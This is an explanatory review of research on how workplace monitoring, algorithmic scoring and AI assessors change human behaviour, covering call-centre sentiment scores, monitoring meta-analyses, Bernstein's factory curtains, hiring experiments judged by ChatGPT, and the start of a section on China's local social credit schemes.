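Call centres have gone furthest in turning recordings into ratings. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) draws on a November 2025 survey of more than 700 workers in several UK call centres and interviews with union representatives from eight call centres. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of respondents worked under constant voice recording, which typically came with sentiment analysis, software that rates the emotional content of a call.

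Supervisors used to judge workers by listening to a sample of their calls. The software can analyse every call, which in principle makes the average fairer because one bad call affects it less. But some workers saw their scores drop after the software was introduced and couldn't find out why. Managers and suppliers typically told staff that it analysed only the technical content of a conversation. Many of the union representatives suspected that it also scored tone, or gave lower scores to neurodiverse workers and people with certain accents.

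According to the representatives, sentiment-related measures can change a worker's variable pay by up to 40%. If a worker earned £2,000 a month, of which £200 was variable, these measures could change their monthly pay by up to £80.

Pannini and Benassi report what workers fear, but not whether workers handle calls differently as a result. A worker who thinks the software penalizes her accent has a reason to soften it, and if her colleagues did the same, the call centre would sound more uniform. Nobody has shown that this is happening. Pannini and Benassi also interviewed union representatives, who hear more from unhappy members than from contented ones.

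Some workers may not respond to the software because they don't know about it. *T&FS*, a Communication Workers Union page on AI, reports that 79.3% of the union's telecoms and finance members in a 2024 survey were unaware of new technology at work and of their ability to challenge it.

Pannini and Benassi found that workers felt less negative about the software where they could easily challenge a score and have a manager correct it. In some call centres such reviews were hard to get, and many managers had a limited understanding of how the scores worked.

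### Whether monitored people work better

Two research teams have pooled smaller studies of electronic monitoring. Ravid and colleagues (2022) covered 94 samples and 23,461 people in the final version of their review. They found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, but it was associated with more stress. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 233 results from 70 samples in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* and reached the same two conclusions.

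The table gives average correlations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 0.1 means that equal-sized groups of monitored and unmonitored workers differ on average by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The first column comes from an earlier version of the first review, Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, which had 73 samples.

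| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues, 2020 version | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |
| Stress | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |
| Counterproductive behaviour | not estimated separately | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) |

The 2020 version did find a small positive correlation of 0.11 for workers' core tasks. The two reviews probably share many studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they drew on separate ones.

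Of the 32 samples that Siegel and colleagues used for performance, 24 came from laboratory studies, most of them small. In one study, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, and in another they folded paper aeroplanes. Such tasks are unlikely to make people fear for their livelihood. The eight workplace samples showed a slight positive correlation between monitoring and performance (0.04), which could easily have arisen by chance.

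### What an average near zero can hide

Both reviews suggest that monitoring helps performance in some places and harms it in others, even though the average effect is close to zero. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlation between monitoring and performance has a standard deviation of 0.10 across studies. If the correlations follow a bell curve around −0.01, four in five lie between −0.14 and 0.12. About one setting in seven would have a correlation above 0.1, and nearly one in five would have one below −0.1. The corresponding range in the 2020 version of the other review is wider, from −0.18 to 0.28.

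Both teams looked for features of monitoring that might explain the differences. Ravid and colleagues found better performance on core tasks when the stated purpose was safety or administration (a correlation of 0.20), and slightly better performance when it was appraisal or preventing losses (0.08). When the employer gave no purpose, the correlation was −0.05 and not significant. Performance was worse when monitoring was more invasive, although this finding is based on only six samples. Workers who knew more about how their employer monitored them were more satisfied and thought the monitoring was fairer, but they did not clearly perform better.

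Siegel and colleagues did not find that the stated purpose made a clear difference. Feedback seemed to matter much more for stress. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.27 when the system gave workers feedback and −0.02 when it didn't. If feedback does add stress, ratings would be a concern, since a score is a form of feedback. But all eleven samples without feedback came from laboratories, while three of the four with feedback came from workplaces. Workplace studies found more stress in general, so the setting may explain the difference instead of feedback.

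Neither review measured the spread of performance among workers, so neither can show whether monitoring made them more alike.

### When the employer gives a reason

A trial that randomly assigned both monitoring and the reason for it gives better evidence on these questions. *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance* (Kala and Lyons, 2025) found that surveillance had no significant effect on performance on average. Clark explains in *Digital Monitoring is No Substitute for Engaged Management for Remote Work Success* that the 434 workers, hired through the online labour market Upwork, all began under surveillance software. Kala and Lyons then split them into low and high performers and randomly assigned workers in each half to one of three messages.

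| Message | Low performers | High performers |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance decision explained | Your work fell short, so the software stays on | Your work was good, so you can turn the software off |
| Software stays on, no reason given | You need to improve. The software stays on | Your work was good. The software stays on |
| Software can go off, no reason given | You need to improve. You can turn the software off | Your work was good. You can turn the software off |

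Low performers who had to keep the software and weren't told why produced about 17% less than those who could turn it off. High performers who were allowed to turn it off without being told why also produced about 17% less than those who had to keep it. According to Scientific American, high performers' productivity didn't fall when they learned that they had earned the change through good work.

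Unexplained surveillance therefore seems to have widened the gap in output between low and high performers. If low performers would produce 80 units and high performers 120 with the software off, then by these estimates they would produce about 66 and 145 with it left on for everyone without explanation. The average would rise only from 100 to about 105, but the gap between the groups would double. This calculation is rough, since it uses two differences that are each probably based on fewer than 150 people, but the result is the opposite of what we would expect if being watched made people behave alike.

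It isn't clear why high performers worked less when their employer stopped watching them. They may have wanted someone to see their good work, or they may have taken the change as a sign that nobody cared about it. They did not treat the end of monitoring as a reward. Clark reports that it did not raise their job satisfaction and that they wanted more pay.

The explanation in this trial tied the surveillance decision to the worker's own results, so workers could see that the employer had judged them by a rule. A general notice about how monitoring works might not have the same effect. British call-centre workers whose scores drop for no visible reason are closer to the unexplained condition, although their pay, unlike the Upwork workers', depends on the score.

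### Hiding better methods from managers

In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) found that workers in one factory, when watched, appeared to follow the rules more closely than they actually did. Researchers who study performance could miss this difference because they usually assume that the employer's records are accurate.

The factory made mobile phones in southern China and employed 14,000 people. Managers could see across floors the length of football fields, and whiteboards at the lines showed hourly output. Bernstein placed three Chinese-born students on the assembly lines as ordinary workers, without telling the other workers or their immediate supervisors. Over a month, the students collected about 800 hours of observations.

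Their colleagues soon taught them two ways to do each job, the official method for when a manager or customer came near and a faster one. On one line, for example, the rules said to stick a barcode label on each part and scan it later. Workers instead scanned the labels while they were still on the roll, and one student estimated that applying the labels this way was at least four times as fast. Others cut the fingertips off their gloves, or moved an extra person to a station meant for one.

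They had no financial reason to do this, because the factory paid a flat rate for each shift. They wanted to meet the targets without having to justify their methods. The suggestion boxes stayed empty, and one experienced worker said that managers wanted data to support new ideas and workers had none to give them.

The factory's records made output look steadier than it was. One student watched a worker write 240 on the whiteboard for each hour without checking the computer that counted the units. Anyone measuring variation in output from the whiteboard would have found none. Like some of the students in Asch's experiments, the workers went along in public without changing their minds.

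Bernstein then tested what would happen if managers could see less. He had planned to make the lines more visible, but when the factory hung a curtain between two lines, a worker remarked that they could be much more productive if curtains closed them off completely. So for five months in 2009, four line-shifts (the day and night shifts of two randomly chosen lines) worked behind curtains, while 28 others carried on as before. The table shows defect-free units per hour, with standard deviations in brackets.

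| Lines | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No curtain | 219 (12.7) | 218 (16.4) |
| Curtain | 216 (16.2) | 240 (24.9) |

Output rose by 24 units on the curtained lines and fell by about 1 on the others, so the simple estimate of the curtain's effect is 25 units, or about 12%. When Bernstein adjusted for lasting differences between lines, the estimate fell to between 14 and 17 units, or 7–8%. Either effect is large for such a small change, but only two physical lines had curtains, so anything unusual about those two could distort the result.

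People sometimes work harder because they know researchers are studying them. Bernstein could partly check for this because the night shift believed the curtains were there for something the day shift was doing. The night shift's output rose even more.

The curtain hid how people worked but not how much they produced, since engineers could follow each line's output on their computers. Behind the curtain, workers taught themselves neighbouring jobs and moved to wherever work was piling up. They said the curtain made the line feel more like a team, and that feeling, rather than privacy, could explain some of the gain. An employer that scores output but not how people work might therefore avoid much of the harm Bernstein found.

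Output also seems to have varied more when workers were hidden. Its standard deviation rose 54% on the curtained lines, compared with 29% on the others. Part of this is because output was higher, and relative to average output the increases were 38% and 30%. The figures describe lines, not individuals, so they are only weak evidence that being watched had kept workers' behavior similar.

Harvard Business Review's *The Transparency Trap* (2014), which summarises Bernstein's research, notes that workers sometimes respond to visibility by no longer experimenting at all. That would be a chilling effect, and it may be more likely under software than under managers. The phone-factory workers could see a manager's coloured hat from across the floor and change their methods before the manager arrived, but a call-centre worker can't do this if software analyses every call.

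### Breaking more rules when watched

In the review by Siegel and colleagues, monitoring had a small positive correlation with counterproductive behaviour, such as wasting time online, working slowly on purpose and mistreating colleagues. An employer would hope for a negative correlation. The result comes from 11 samples, only one of them from a laboratory, so it could arise because employers monitor more closely where they already have trouble.

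The management researcher Chase Thiel and colleagues looked for a causal effect. *Monitoring your employees at work may actually make them slack off* (Mellor, 2022) describes two of their studies. In a survey of about 100 employees, those whose employers monitored them were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, damage property and steal office equipment. Like the correlation, this doesn't show that monitoring caused the behavior. In the second study, the researchers gave 200 American employees a series of tasks and told some of them that they were under electronic surveillance. Those employees cheated more than the others.

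Thiel and colleagues argue that monitored people feel less responsible for their conduct, let the watcher decide what is acceptable, and so pay less attention to their own standards. Foucault predicted nearly the opposite, that watched people will start to discipline themselves.

Siegel and colleagues suggest instead that employees may see monitoring as a sign of distrust that breaks an unwritten bargain, and misbehave to get even. The two explanations lead to different predictions when workers have helped design the monitoring system and regard it as fair. Their resentment should mostly disappear, but they might still hand responsibility to the system. Thiel and colleagues advise giving employees a say in what an employer monitors, which would work better if resentment were the main cause.

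In either case, one experiment with 200 people can't show how often this happens at work. The effect should also depend on whether the monitor can detect the violation someone is considering. A worker who feels no responsibility for being honest may still not steal from a stockroom if there is a camera in it.

### Keeping know-how out of the record

An employer may also use recordings of work to train AI that can do the same job. According to Cullen and colleagues, AI firms often ask call centres for recordings of their best workers so that a chatbot can copy how they solve problems. This gives skilled workers a reason to keep some of what they know out of the recordings.

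In the model, a worker and her employer bargain over her wage in each of two periods, and the wage depends on how much the employer would lose without her. Suppose her work is worth 10, the employer would have nothing without her, and they split the gain equally. She earns 5. If recordings from the first period let AI produce 6 without her, she adds only 4 in the second period and earns 2. If she holds back enough know-how that the AI can produce only 3, she earns 3.5.

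Employers can anticipate that workers will hold back, so they pay less in the first period, and the AI they end up with is worse. Under some conditions everyone loses, and the employer would have done better to promise never to train AI on the recordings.

To test whether people would respond this way, Cullen and colleagues ran an online experiment with 1,039 employed Americans. Everyone watched a short video about what AI can do at work. One version added that employers can train such systems on data from monitoring their staff.

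People who saw that version were more likely to say they would refuse extra monitoring or leave their work undocumented. Some participants had useful information about their work in personal emails, chats or AI prompts. Among them, those who had seen the added information were about 6% less willing to share any of it with their employer. They were also 10% more likely to accept a pay cut in return for a ban on monitoring individual work.

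These answers describe what people expect to do, and the video had just given them a reason to be wary. The most realistic test concerned the survey itself, because many participants earned extra money by answering surveys. Participants who had learned about training data were less willing to let AI learn from their answers, and they wanted more money for a longer survey designed to train it. That choice was obviously connected to their income, though it was a small choice.

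People probably withhold the know-how that the company's manuals leave out. More than 80% of participants said they had such knowledge about dealing with clients. If workers follow the manual while an employer records them and save their own methods for other times, the records will make them look more alike than they are, as happened in Bernstein's factory. The phone workers there hid their methods to avoid arguments with managers, but these workers would be protecting their future wages. Better managers therefore wouldn't solve the problem, though letting workers own their data might. In the model, workers stop withholding know-how if they can sell their own data, but each sale weakens the bargaining position of colleagues with similar skills. Cullen and colleagues find that collective ownership avoids this.

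### When monitoring does raise compliance

Monitoring can work very well when the rule is simple and a sensor can record whether people follow it. In American hospitals, fewer than half of caregivers consistently wash their hands before seeing a patient. Staats, Dai, Hofmann and Milkman studied 42 hospitals that gave more than 5,200 caregivers badges to record each use of a soap or sanitiser dispenser. Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance* and UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* summarise the results.

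Daily dispenser use per bed rose more than 60%, from 28 to 46, as soon as the badges arrived. Workers without badges did not change their habits. Use kept rising until the 20th month and then declined. After three years it had fallen back to its level in the first month of monitoring, still far above the level before the badges. The researchers calculated that at that rate of decline, the whole gain would take ten years to disappear.

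The gain lasted only while the badges were in use. In units that stopped tracking individuals but kept counting dispenser use, it fell to about 28 times a day, compared with 35 before monitoring began. The insured drivers studied by Jin and Vasserman also lost their improvement once the device was removed, but there was no sign that they became worse than other drivers.

The researchers suspect that monitoring replaced caregivers' own reasons for washing their hands, so when it ended, they had neither those reasons nor the monitoring to motivate them. Dai, one of the four researchers, acknowledged that they had no data on the caregivers' psychology. The hospitals also chose which units would stop monitoring, so something else about those units, such as weaker management, may have contributed to the drop in handwashing.

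Units with stronger norms of hand hygiene gained more from the badges. If staff in those units already washed their hands more, monitoring increased the differences between units. Average dispenser use can't show whether staff within a unit became more alike.

*Out of sight, out of mind* (Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski, 2020) compared electronic counts with human audits and found that being observed improved hand hygiene for only a limited time. Police body cameras seem to follow a similar pattern. König's 2025 review of workplace monitoring pointed to growing evidence that the cameras don't significantly change the behaviour of officers or the public in the long term.

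The success in hospitals is consistent with the near-zero averages for job performance. Siegel and colleagues deliberately left out studies of hand hygiene because it is a single, well-defined behaviour, whereas most jobs have many parts. Monitoring can still sometimes improve more complicated work. *Conspicuous monitoring and remote work* (Jensen, Lyons and colleagues, 2020) reports a field experiment in Kenya with remote workers who did several kinds of task. Making the monitors' activity more visible improved performance, although neither the pay contracts nor the monitoring technology changed.

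People may also follow a simple rule more closely without serving its purpose. Limits on driving hours exist to keep tired lorry drivers off the road. Scientific American describes a 2020 study in which electronically monitored drivers were less likely to exceed their daily limit but more likely to crash. Perhaps they hurried to finish their routes within the permitted time, and a device that logs only hours would record that as compliance.

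## Guessing what the machine wants: assessment by AI

Job applicants who learn that an AI will assess them are often told nothing else about it, so they have to guess what it looks for. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, found that people tend to make similar guesses. They expect AI to value analytical thinking over feeling and intuition, and they describe themselves to match. Goergen and colleagues call this the AI assessment effect. The effect is a promising place to look for conformity, because hidden criteria can make people more alike only if people make similar guesses about them.

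### Describing oneself to an AI

The evidence comes from 12 studies with 13,342 participants, most of them paid volunteers recruited online. In the first main study, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college. Half read that an AI would assess how they approached a task, and half read that a person would. Nobody learned what the task was. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with statements like "I would figure things out logically" and "I would go by what felt good to me".

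People facing the AI averaged higher on the analytical statements than people facing a person (6.00 versus 5.59, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations) and lower on the intuitive statements (4.20 versus 4.82, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations). Participants also thought that an AI would put more weight on analytical traits than a person would. In a statistical analysis, this belief accounted for nearly three-quarters of the rise in analytical answers and a little over half of the fall in intuitive ones.

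Four replications found effects of 0.22 to 0.72 standard deviations. Among 1,166 Americans chosen to match the population's age, gender and ethnicity, the effect was 0.30. Goergen and colleagues tested whether the effect depended on more than a dozen personal characteristics, including knowledge of AI and personality. Only age clearly mattered, with younger people responding more. With so many tests, this result could be chance.

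In another study, people who described how they approach tasks without any mention of assessment averaged 5.42 on the analytical statements, compared with 5.60 for people facing a human assessor and 5.85 for people facing an AI. Applicants therefore adjust their answers for human assessors too, but by less than half as much. Self-ratings can't show whether people would also work more analytically, and so comply with what they think the AI rewards, or are gaming it by changing only their description.

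When the participants returned at least four days later, many had a different assessor. Those who faced both rated themselves 6.00 when the AI assessed them and 5.52 when the person did. Goergen and colleagues imagined an employer that accepts only candidates who score above 6. They calculated that 27% of participants would get the job if an AI assessed them but not if a person did.

That figure overstates the change, because other participants would get the job only with a human assessor. The article's main text doesn't report how many, but it was probably a fair number. The changes in people's ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, more than twice the average change, so many people must have rated themselves as less analytical for the AI. Some of this variation is inconsistency, since people rarely answer the same questions the same way a few days apart. An employer with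 a fixed number of jobs could also raise its threshold if every candidate's score went up.

Rating oneself in an imaginary application has no consequences, so Goergen and colleagues also ran a test with a real outcome. They asked 1,789 people to rank eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranking would decide who joined an actual research pool. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 if they take the top four places, 26 if they take the bottom four, and 18 if the two kinds are evenly balanced. The median total was 18 for people who expected a person to judge the ranking and 16 for those who expected an algorithm, a difference equivalent to moving one analytical attribute up two places.

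### Weaker evidence from real applicants

Outside the survey panels, Goergen and colleagues posted two advertisements on Upwork for someone to plan an event, identical except that one said an AI would assess applications and the other said a person would. Applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). The average was 4.41 for the AI-assessed job and 4.02 for the human-assessed one. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 24.

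The platform did not allow proper random assignment, so the researchers invited freelancers to the two jobs in alternating batches. Of the 1,861 they invited, only 354 applied, and 278 remained after exclusions. If more analytical freelancers were more willing to apply to an AI, the averages would differ even if nobody had changed their self-description.

They also surveyed 1,421 people who had just taken a game-based test from Equalture, a recruitment software company that hadn't told them who or what would assess them. Those who suspected an algorithm were more likely to say they had adjusted their behaviour, but the correlation was only 0.12. The suspicion may not have caused the adjustment, since people who try hard to impress assessors may also think more about who is assessing them.

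### Whether the candidates became more alike

The article reports that the average moved, but its main text doesn't give each group's standard deviation, so it doesn't show that candidates became more alike. Goergen and colleagues have posted their data, so other researchers could check, but the seven-point ratings would be hard to interpret. The average is 6.00, so many people are already close to the top of the scale. If everyone tried to raise their rating by the same amount, those people would reach the maximum and the ratings would bunch together. The ranking task would be a better test because its typical answer is near the middle.

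Personal characteristics play a small role, which may mean that most people shift by a similar amount. If they do, as under a score where more is better, the spread between people stays the same.

Some public statements about the research go further than its results. De Bellis says "We become what we believe AI wants to see" in the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour*, but the studies measured only how people described themselves for a few minutes, not whether they changed. The American Association for Physician Leadership's *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates’ Behavior*, a reprint of a 2025 Harvard Business Review article on the research, more cautiously calls the candidates' self-presentation "potentially more homogeneous".

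### Changing what people believe about the AI

If a belief about AI causes the effect, changing the belief should change people's answers. Goergen and colleagues tested this in two experiments with the ranking task. In the first, some participants had to write why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. In the second, some read that it is a mistake to think algorithms can't process emotions and intuition, and had to give a reason why this one might focus on them.

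The table shows the median rank totals. A lower total means that people put their analytical attributes higher.

| Experiment | Human assessor | Algorithm | Algorithm, after the writing task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consider why your expectations might be wrong | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Consider why it might value emotions and intuition | 20 | 19 | 21 |

The first writing task removed the effect and the second reversed it. These results are better evidence about the cause than the statistical breakdown. However, 196 people dropped out of the writing group in the first experiment, compared with 27 and 28 in the other groups, so those who remained may have differed. The second set of instructions also came close to telling participants which traits to emphasise. Even so, both results suggest that people present whatever they think the particular assessor wants, rather than a fixed "AI persona".

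### Working for an AI judge

An applicant can reorder a list of traits in a minute, but doing a job differently takes more effort. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) tested whether people also change how they work when an AI will judge the result. They paid 208 Americans to write captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 photographs. About half learned that ChatGPT would judge their captions, and the rest that a graduate student would. A caption earned a $1 bonus if it ranked in the top 30% for its photograph among captions with the same kind of judge. People who expected ChatGPT to mark more leniently therefore had no reason to try less hard.

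Participants wrote longer captions when ChatGPT was the judge than when a person was (an average of 251 characters, compared with 229), but spent less time on them (85 seconds, compared with 94). They pasted text into 20.1% of the captions for ChatGPT and 10.4% of those for a person. Almog and colleagues treat pasting as a sign of outside help, often from an AI. Pasting accounts for the difference in time, because pasted captions took about a third as long as the others. Most participants apparently worked about as long for ChatGPT as for a person.

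The large number of captions (4,160) makes the doubling in pasting look more certain than it is. Twenty-six people pasted text into at least 18 of their 20 captions, and by a rough calculation they produced about three-quarters of all the pasted captions. If a few of them had been in the other group, the gap would have been much smaller.

ChatGPT and three graduate students then graded every caption from 0 to 9 on how interesting, effortful and accurate it was. ChatGPT and the students disagreed about which group did better.

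| Grader | Captions written for a person | Captions written for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Graduate students | 4.97 | 5.07 |

Both kinds of grader gave higher grades to longer captions. Almog and colleagues found that quality fell when they compared captions of equal length: those written for ChatGPT scored lower with both kinds of grader, by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation. But having an AI judge also changed how long the captions were, so this comparison shows only that people achieved less with each sentence. An employer would still receive slightly better captions overall, judging by the graduate students' grades.

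Pasted captions tended to get better grades, so outside help doesn't explain the lower quality at a given length. Participants may have cared less about impressing a machine. When asked how happy a high score made them, apart from the money, those with a human judge averaged 4.41 out of 5, and those with ChatGPT averaged 4.09.

Almog and colleagues do not report whether the captions became more similar to one another. If more people pasted text from the same chatbot, their captions may have shared its phrasing even if nobody was trying to be typical or to guess what the judge likes.

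An employer might accept some loss of quality because the savings are so large. The three graduate students took an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480, or about 52 cents per grade. Grading all the captions with ChatGPT cost $11.67, or about 0.3 cents per caption, and writing and running the program took a day. At ChatGPT's price, a company can afford to grade everything its staff write and could spend part of the savings on human checks.

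### Fewer ideas under an AI monitor

The caption writers were judged only after they had finished, but Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, studied people who thought an AI was watching them as they worked. In two of their four experiments, students on a Zoom call thought up themes for a theme park while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" monitored them. The feed was really a Zoom account that the researchers controlled. After three minutes, every group got a message saying that it wasn't producing enough ideas. Each student then spent five minutes alone listing attractions for the park.

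The table gives the average number of ideas per student, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Experiment | Human monitor | Supposed AI monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 157 students | 8.37 (4.79) | 6.07 (4.10) |
| 117 students | 7.74 (4.16) | 6.18 (2.98) |

In the larger experiment, the research assistant came in and spoke to the students while the AI sent a written message, so a friendlier manner could have explained the gap. In the smaller one, both monitors stayed on the call without video and sent written messages, and the gap shrank but remained. Students also criticised the AI monitor more often when they could comment on the study. In the larger experiment, 30.9% did so, compared with 6.6% for the human monitor. In the smaller one, 11.7% criticised the AI monitor and none criticised the human.

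These are among the few results on AI assessment that include a measure of spread, and in both experiments the number of ideas varied less among students under the AI monitor. However, counts have less room to vary when people produce fewer ideas. As a share of the average, the standard deviation rose from 57% to 68% in the larger experiment and fell from 54% to 48% in the smaller one, so there is no consistent sign that students became more alike. Schlund and Zitek did not report how good or how similar the ideas were, so two students with six ideas each might have listed the same six rides or twelve different ones.

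Schlund and Zitek expected people to do less under an AI monitor because it would make them feel less free. Students did report less autonomy under the AI, and those who felt less free criticised it more, but these students did not produce fewer ideas than others in the same condition. The students may have been uneasy or distracted rather than rebellious.

People did less for an AI monitor here but wrote more for an AI judge in the caption experiment, probably because of pay. The caption writers could earn up to $20 by pleasing the judge, whereas the students got their course credit or gift card however many ideas they had. The students also received automated criticism, based on no real evidence, for not doing enough. The experiments differ in other ways too. For example, Schlund and Zitek ran theirs before ChatGPT was available to the public. Isolating the effect of pay would require varying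 it within a single experiment.

### Feedback that nobody else uses

Schlund and Zitek's other two experiments relied on what people said. In one, 107 people who recalled being monitored by both an AI and a person remembered wanting to resist the AI more, for example by avoiding or trying to game it. In the last experiment, 814 people imagined selling products by phone while either an algorithm or a person analysed a sample of their calls. Some read that the analysis would evaluate their performance, and others that it would give them feedback to help them develop.

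On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' intention to quit averaged 5.20 when an algorithm evaluated them and 4.92 when a person did, a difference that was only marginally significant. When the monitoring provided developmental feedback instead, the averages were lower, at 4.34 for the algorithm and 4.55 for the person. The purpose of the monitoring mattered much more than whether an algorithm or a person did it.

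An employer can't get this result just by relabeling its scoring system. Feedback that only the worker uses is not an algorithmic rating. Schlund and Zitek warn of a backlash if an employer calls monitoring developmental and then uses it to evaluate people.

### Staying out of the pool

Some people avoid AI assessors. *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) measured this with 1,191 people in the United Kingdom. Each wrote a short application for a job doing sums, then decided whether to submit it to each of four kinds of assessor. Applying paid £16 if the application ranked first of four and nothing otherwise, while not applying paid a guaranteed £4. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would apply if they thought their chance of ranking first was above one in four.

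| Who scores the application | Men who applied | Women who applied |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| A person who has seen ChatGPT's score | 32.4% | 31.0% |
| ChatGPT, after seeing a person's score | 31.0% | 29.8% |
| ChatGPT | 30.0% | 28.8% |

When ChatGPT alone assessed applications, the share of people who applied fell by 3.2 percentage points among men and 4.6 among women. Everyone used the same written application for all four assessors, so changes in self-presentation can't explain these figures. However, participants made the four decisions together, which drew attention to the assessor. Real applicants usually see one advertisement at a time and may think less about who will assess them.

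Applications fell more among women, but the difference between the sexes could easily be due to chance. The pattern is clearer when Irlenbusch and colleagues divide participants by their taste for competition. Earlier in the experiment, participants had chosen between a fixed payment for each correct sum and a tournament in which only the best of four earned anything. Among those who had avoided the tournament, applications fell by 4.5 points for men and 4.2 for women. Among those who had chosen it, men's applications barely changed, while the number of women applying fell from 102 to 92. The larger overall fall among women therefore comes from a net change of ten people, which was not statistically significant on its own.

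The table shows how withdrawal can make an applicant pool look more uniform. It gives the number of applicants of each type, calculated from the published percentages.

| Assessor | Chose the tournament earlier | Avoided it | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 224 | 172 | 57% |
| ChatGPT | 212 | 138 | 61% |

The AI assessor led a fifth of the less competitive applicants to withdraw, but only about one in twenty of the competitive ones. The variance in competitiveness among the remaining applicants fell by about 3%, although nobody had become more competitive. If the competitive applicants had left instead, the variance would at first have risen.

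Irlenbusch and colleagues had every application scored, and the results showed that those who stayed out were not necessarily weak candidates. Women who had avoided the tournament expected ChatGPT to give them 5.86 out of 10 on average, but it gave them 6.24. Low expectations do not fully explain the withdrawal, because the fall in applications was almost unchanged after controlling for the scores people expected.

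AI assessment can also attract applicants. Irlenbusch and colleagues cite field experiments by Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci on technology jobs, in which the prospect of AI assessment more than doubled the share of women among the top applicants. The women expected the AI to be less prejudiced than a human recruiter. Whether people withdraw probably depends on what they think the alternative is like. A British participant facing an anonymous human scorer may have had little reason to expect prejudice.

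### Adding a person to the process

The EU's AI Act treats AI hiring systems as high-risk and requires human oversight, so it matters whether involving a person changes these reactions. In the experiment by Irlenbusch and colleagues, applications recovered most when a person made the final decision. Goergen and colleagues found a similar pattern in self-presentation. The median rank total was 18 for an AI alone, 19 when an AI handled the early stages and a person made the final choice, and 20 for a person alone.

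*Let Me Check on You* (2026) found no such benefit from adding human supervisors to AI monitoring. In the experiment, 2,172 Dutch adults read about workplaces where human supervisors, AI or both monitored safety. They expected work under AI to be less satisfying and less meaningful, with or without human supervisors, even though they considered the AI systems as effective as human ones. The jobs were hypothetical, and participants made no decisions with money at stake. Human involvement may reassure an applicant who wants a person to make the final decision but do little for a worker who dislikes being watched by a machine all day.

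### Once people learn what the AI rewards

The belief experiments suggest that the analytical tilt would disappear if applicants had good information about what the AI rewards. If they learned that it rewarded warmth, they would probably still adjust to the assessor, but by presenting themselves as warm.

At present, people seem to be bad at guessing what an AI judge rewards. In the caption experiment, even ChatGPT gave higher grades to captions written for a person. People also wrote shorter captions for human judges, although an extra 100 characters raised the grades given by graduate students by about 1 point and those given by ChatGPT by only 0.5.

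General knowledge of AI assessors might not help applicants much either, because one system can be lenient and another harsh. Research by Sliwka and Rilke, described in ECONtribute's *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like behavior in performance evaluation* (2026), found that AI tends to be lenient and to avoid negative judgments, especially without objective standards. But in the hiring experiment, which Rilke also worked on, ChatGPT was harsher than the human scorers on average, and its scores varied about twice as much.

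Most applicants have few chances to learn what the AI evaluates. Like the freelancers Rahman studied, they can't see the rules, and employers seldom explain rejections. According to the reprinted article, applicants share their intuitions in blogs and videos, which could spread wrong guesses as easily as right ones. The article advises employers to tell candidates exactly what the AI evaluates.

Following that advice should make selection fairer to people who don't read the forums, but it could increase conformity. Candidates who now aim at different targets would all aim at the published one, which should make them more alike if the AI scores a particular level of some trait highest, rather than always scoring more of it higher.

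Transparency has other benefits and risks. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users*, a theoretical paper, finds that a firm can gain from publishing its rule because people then invest in qualities the firm values, though those people may not always be better off. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, warn that making algorithmic scores transparent can have considerable side effects, including feedback loops, if firms adopt such measures in isolation. For example, someone who learns that an AI rates them as unintuitive might stop trying to be intuitive, and so confirm the score.

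None of these experiments followed applicants through repeated assessments with feedback. A recruitment platform could do so by showing its criteria to a random half of its applicants, then comparing the average and standard deviation of the two halves' answers over several applications. It would also need to count the people who stopped applying.

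## Scoring civic and moral conduct: China's local social credit pilots

Residents can't easily escape a score that their city computes for every adult, whereas job applicants can avoid an AI assessor by not applying. A city can also score conduct that no employer would see, such as how people treat their parents. China's social credit system therefore seems the obvious place to look for evidence that ratings make whole populations behave alike, though it is very different from its reputation abroad.

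### Four systems under one name

China has no single national score that follows every citizen, and the original plan didn't include one, according to *China’s Social Credit System in 2021*, a report by the German research institute MERICS last updated in May 2022. Foreign accounts often describe such a score nonetheless. The Stanford SCCEI brief on Meritown explains that "social credit" covers four types of system. Courts and agencies keep blacklists of serious offenders, the government runs a financial credit reporting system, and technology companies compute commercial scores like Zhima Credit. Some city governments also give and deduct points for everyday conduct.

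Only the city schemes rate civic and moral conduct broadly, and most cities don't have one. Liu and Rona-Tas (2024) put the number at 19 out of about 330 cities. Chen and Grossklags (2025), in *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China*, found 56 schemes in early 2024, 55 run by cities and one by Hainan province. Their count includes small county-level cities and schemes that still had no clear scoring method, which probably explains much of the difference. Even by the higher count, only about 8% of China's roughly 700 cities had a scheme.

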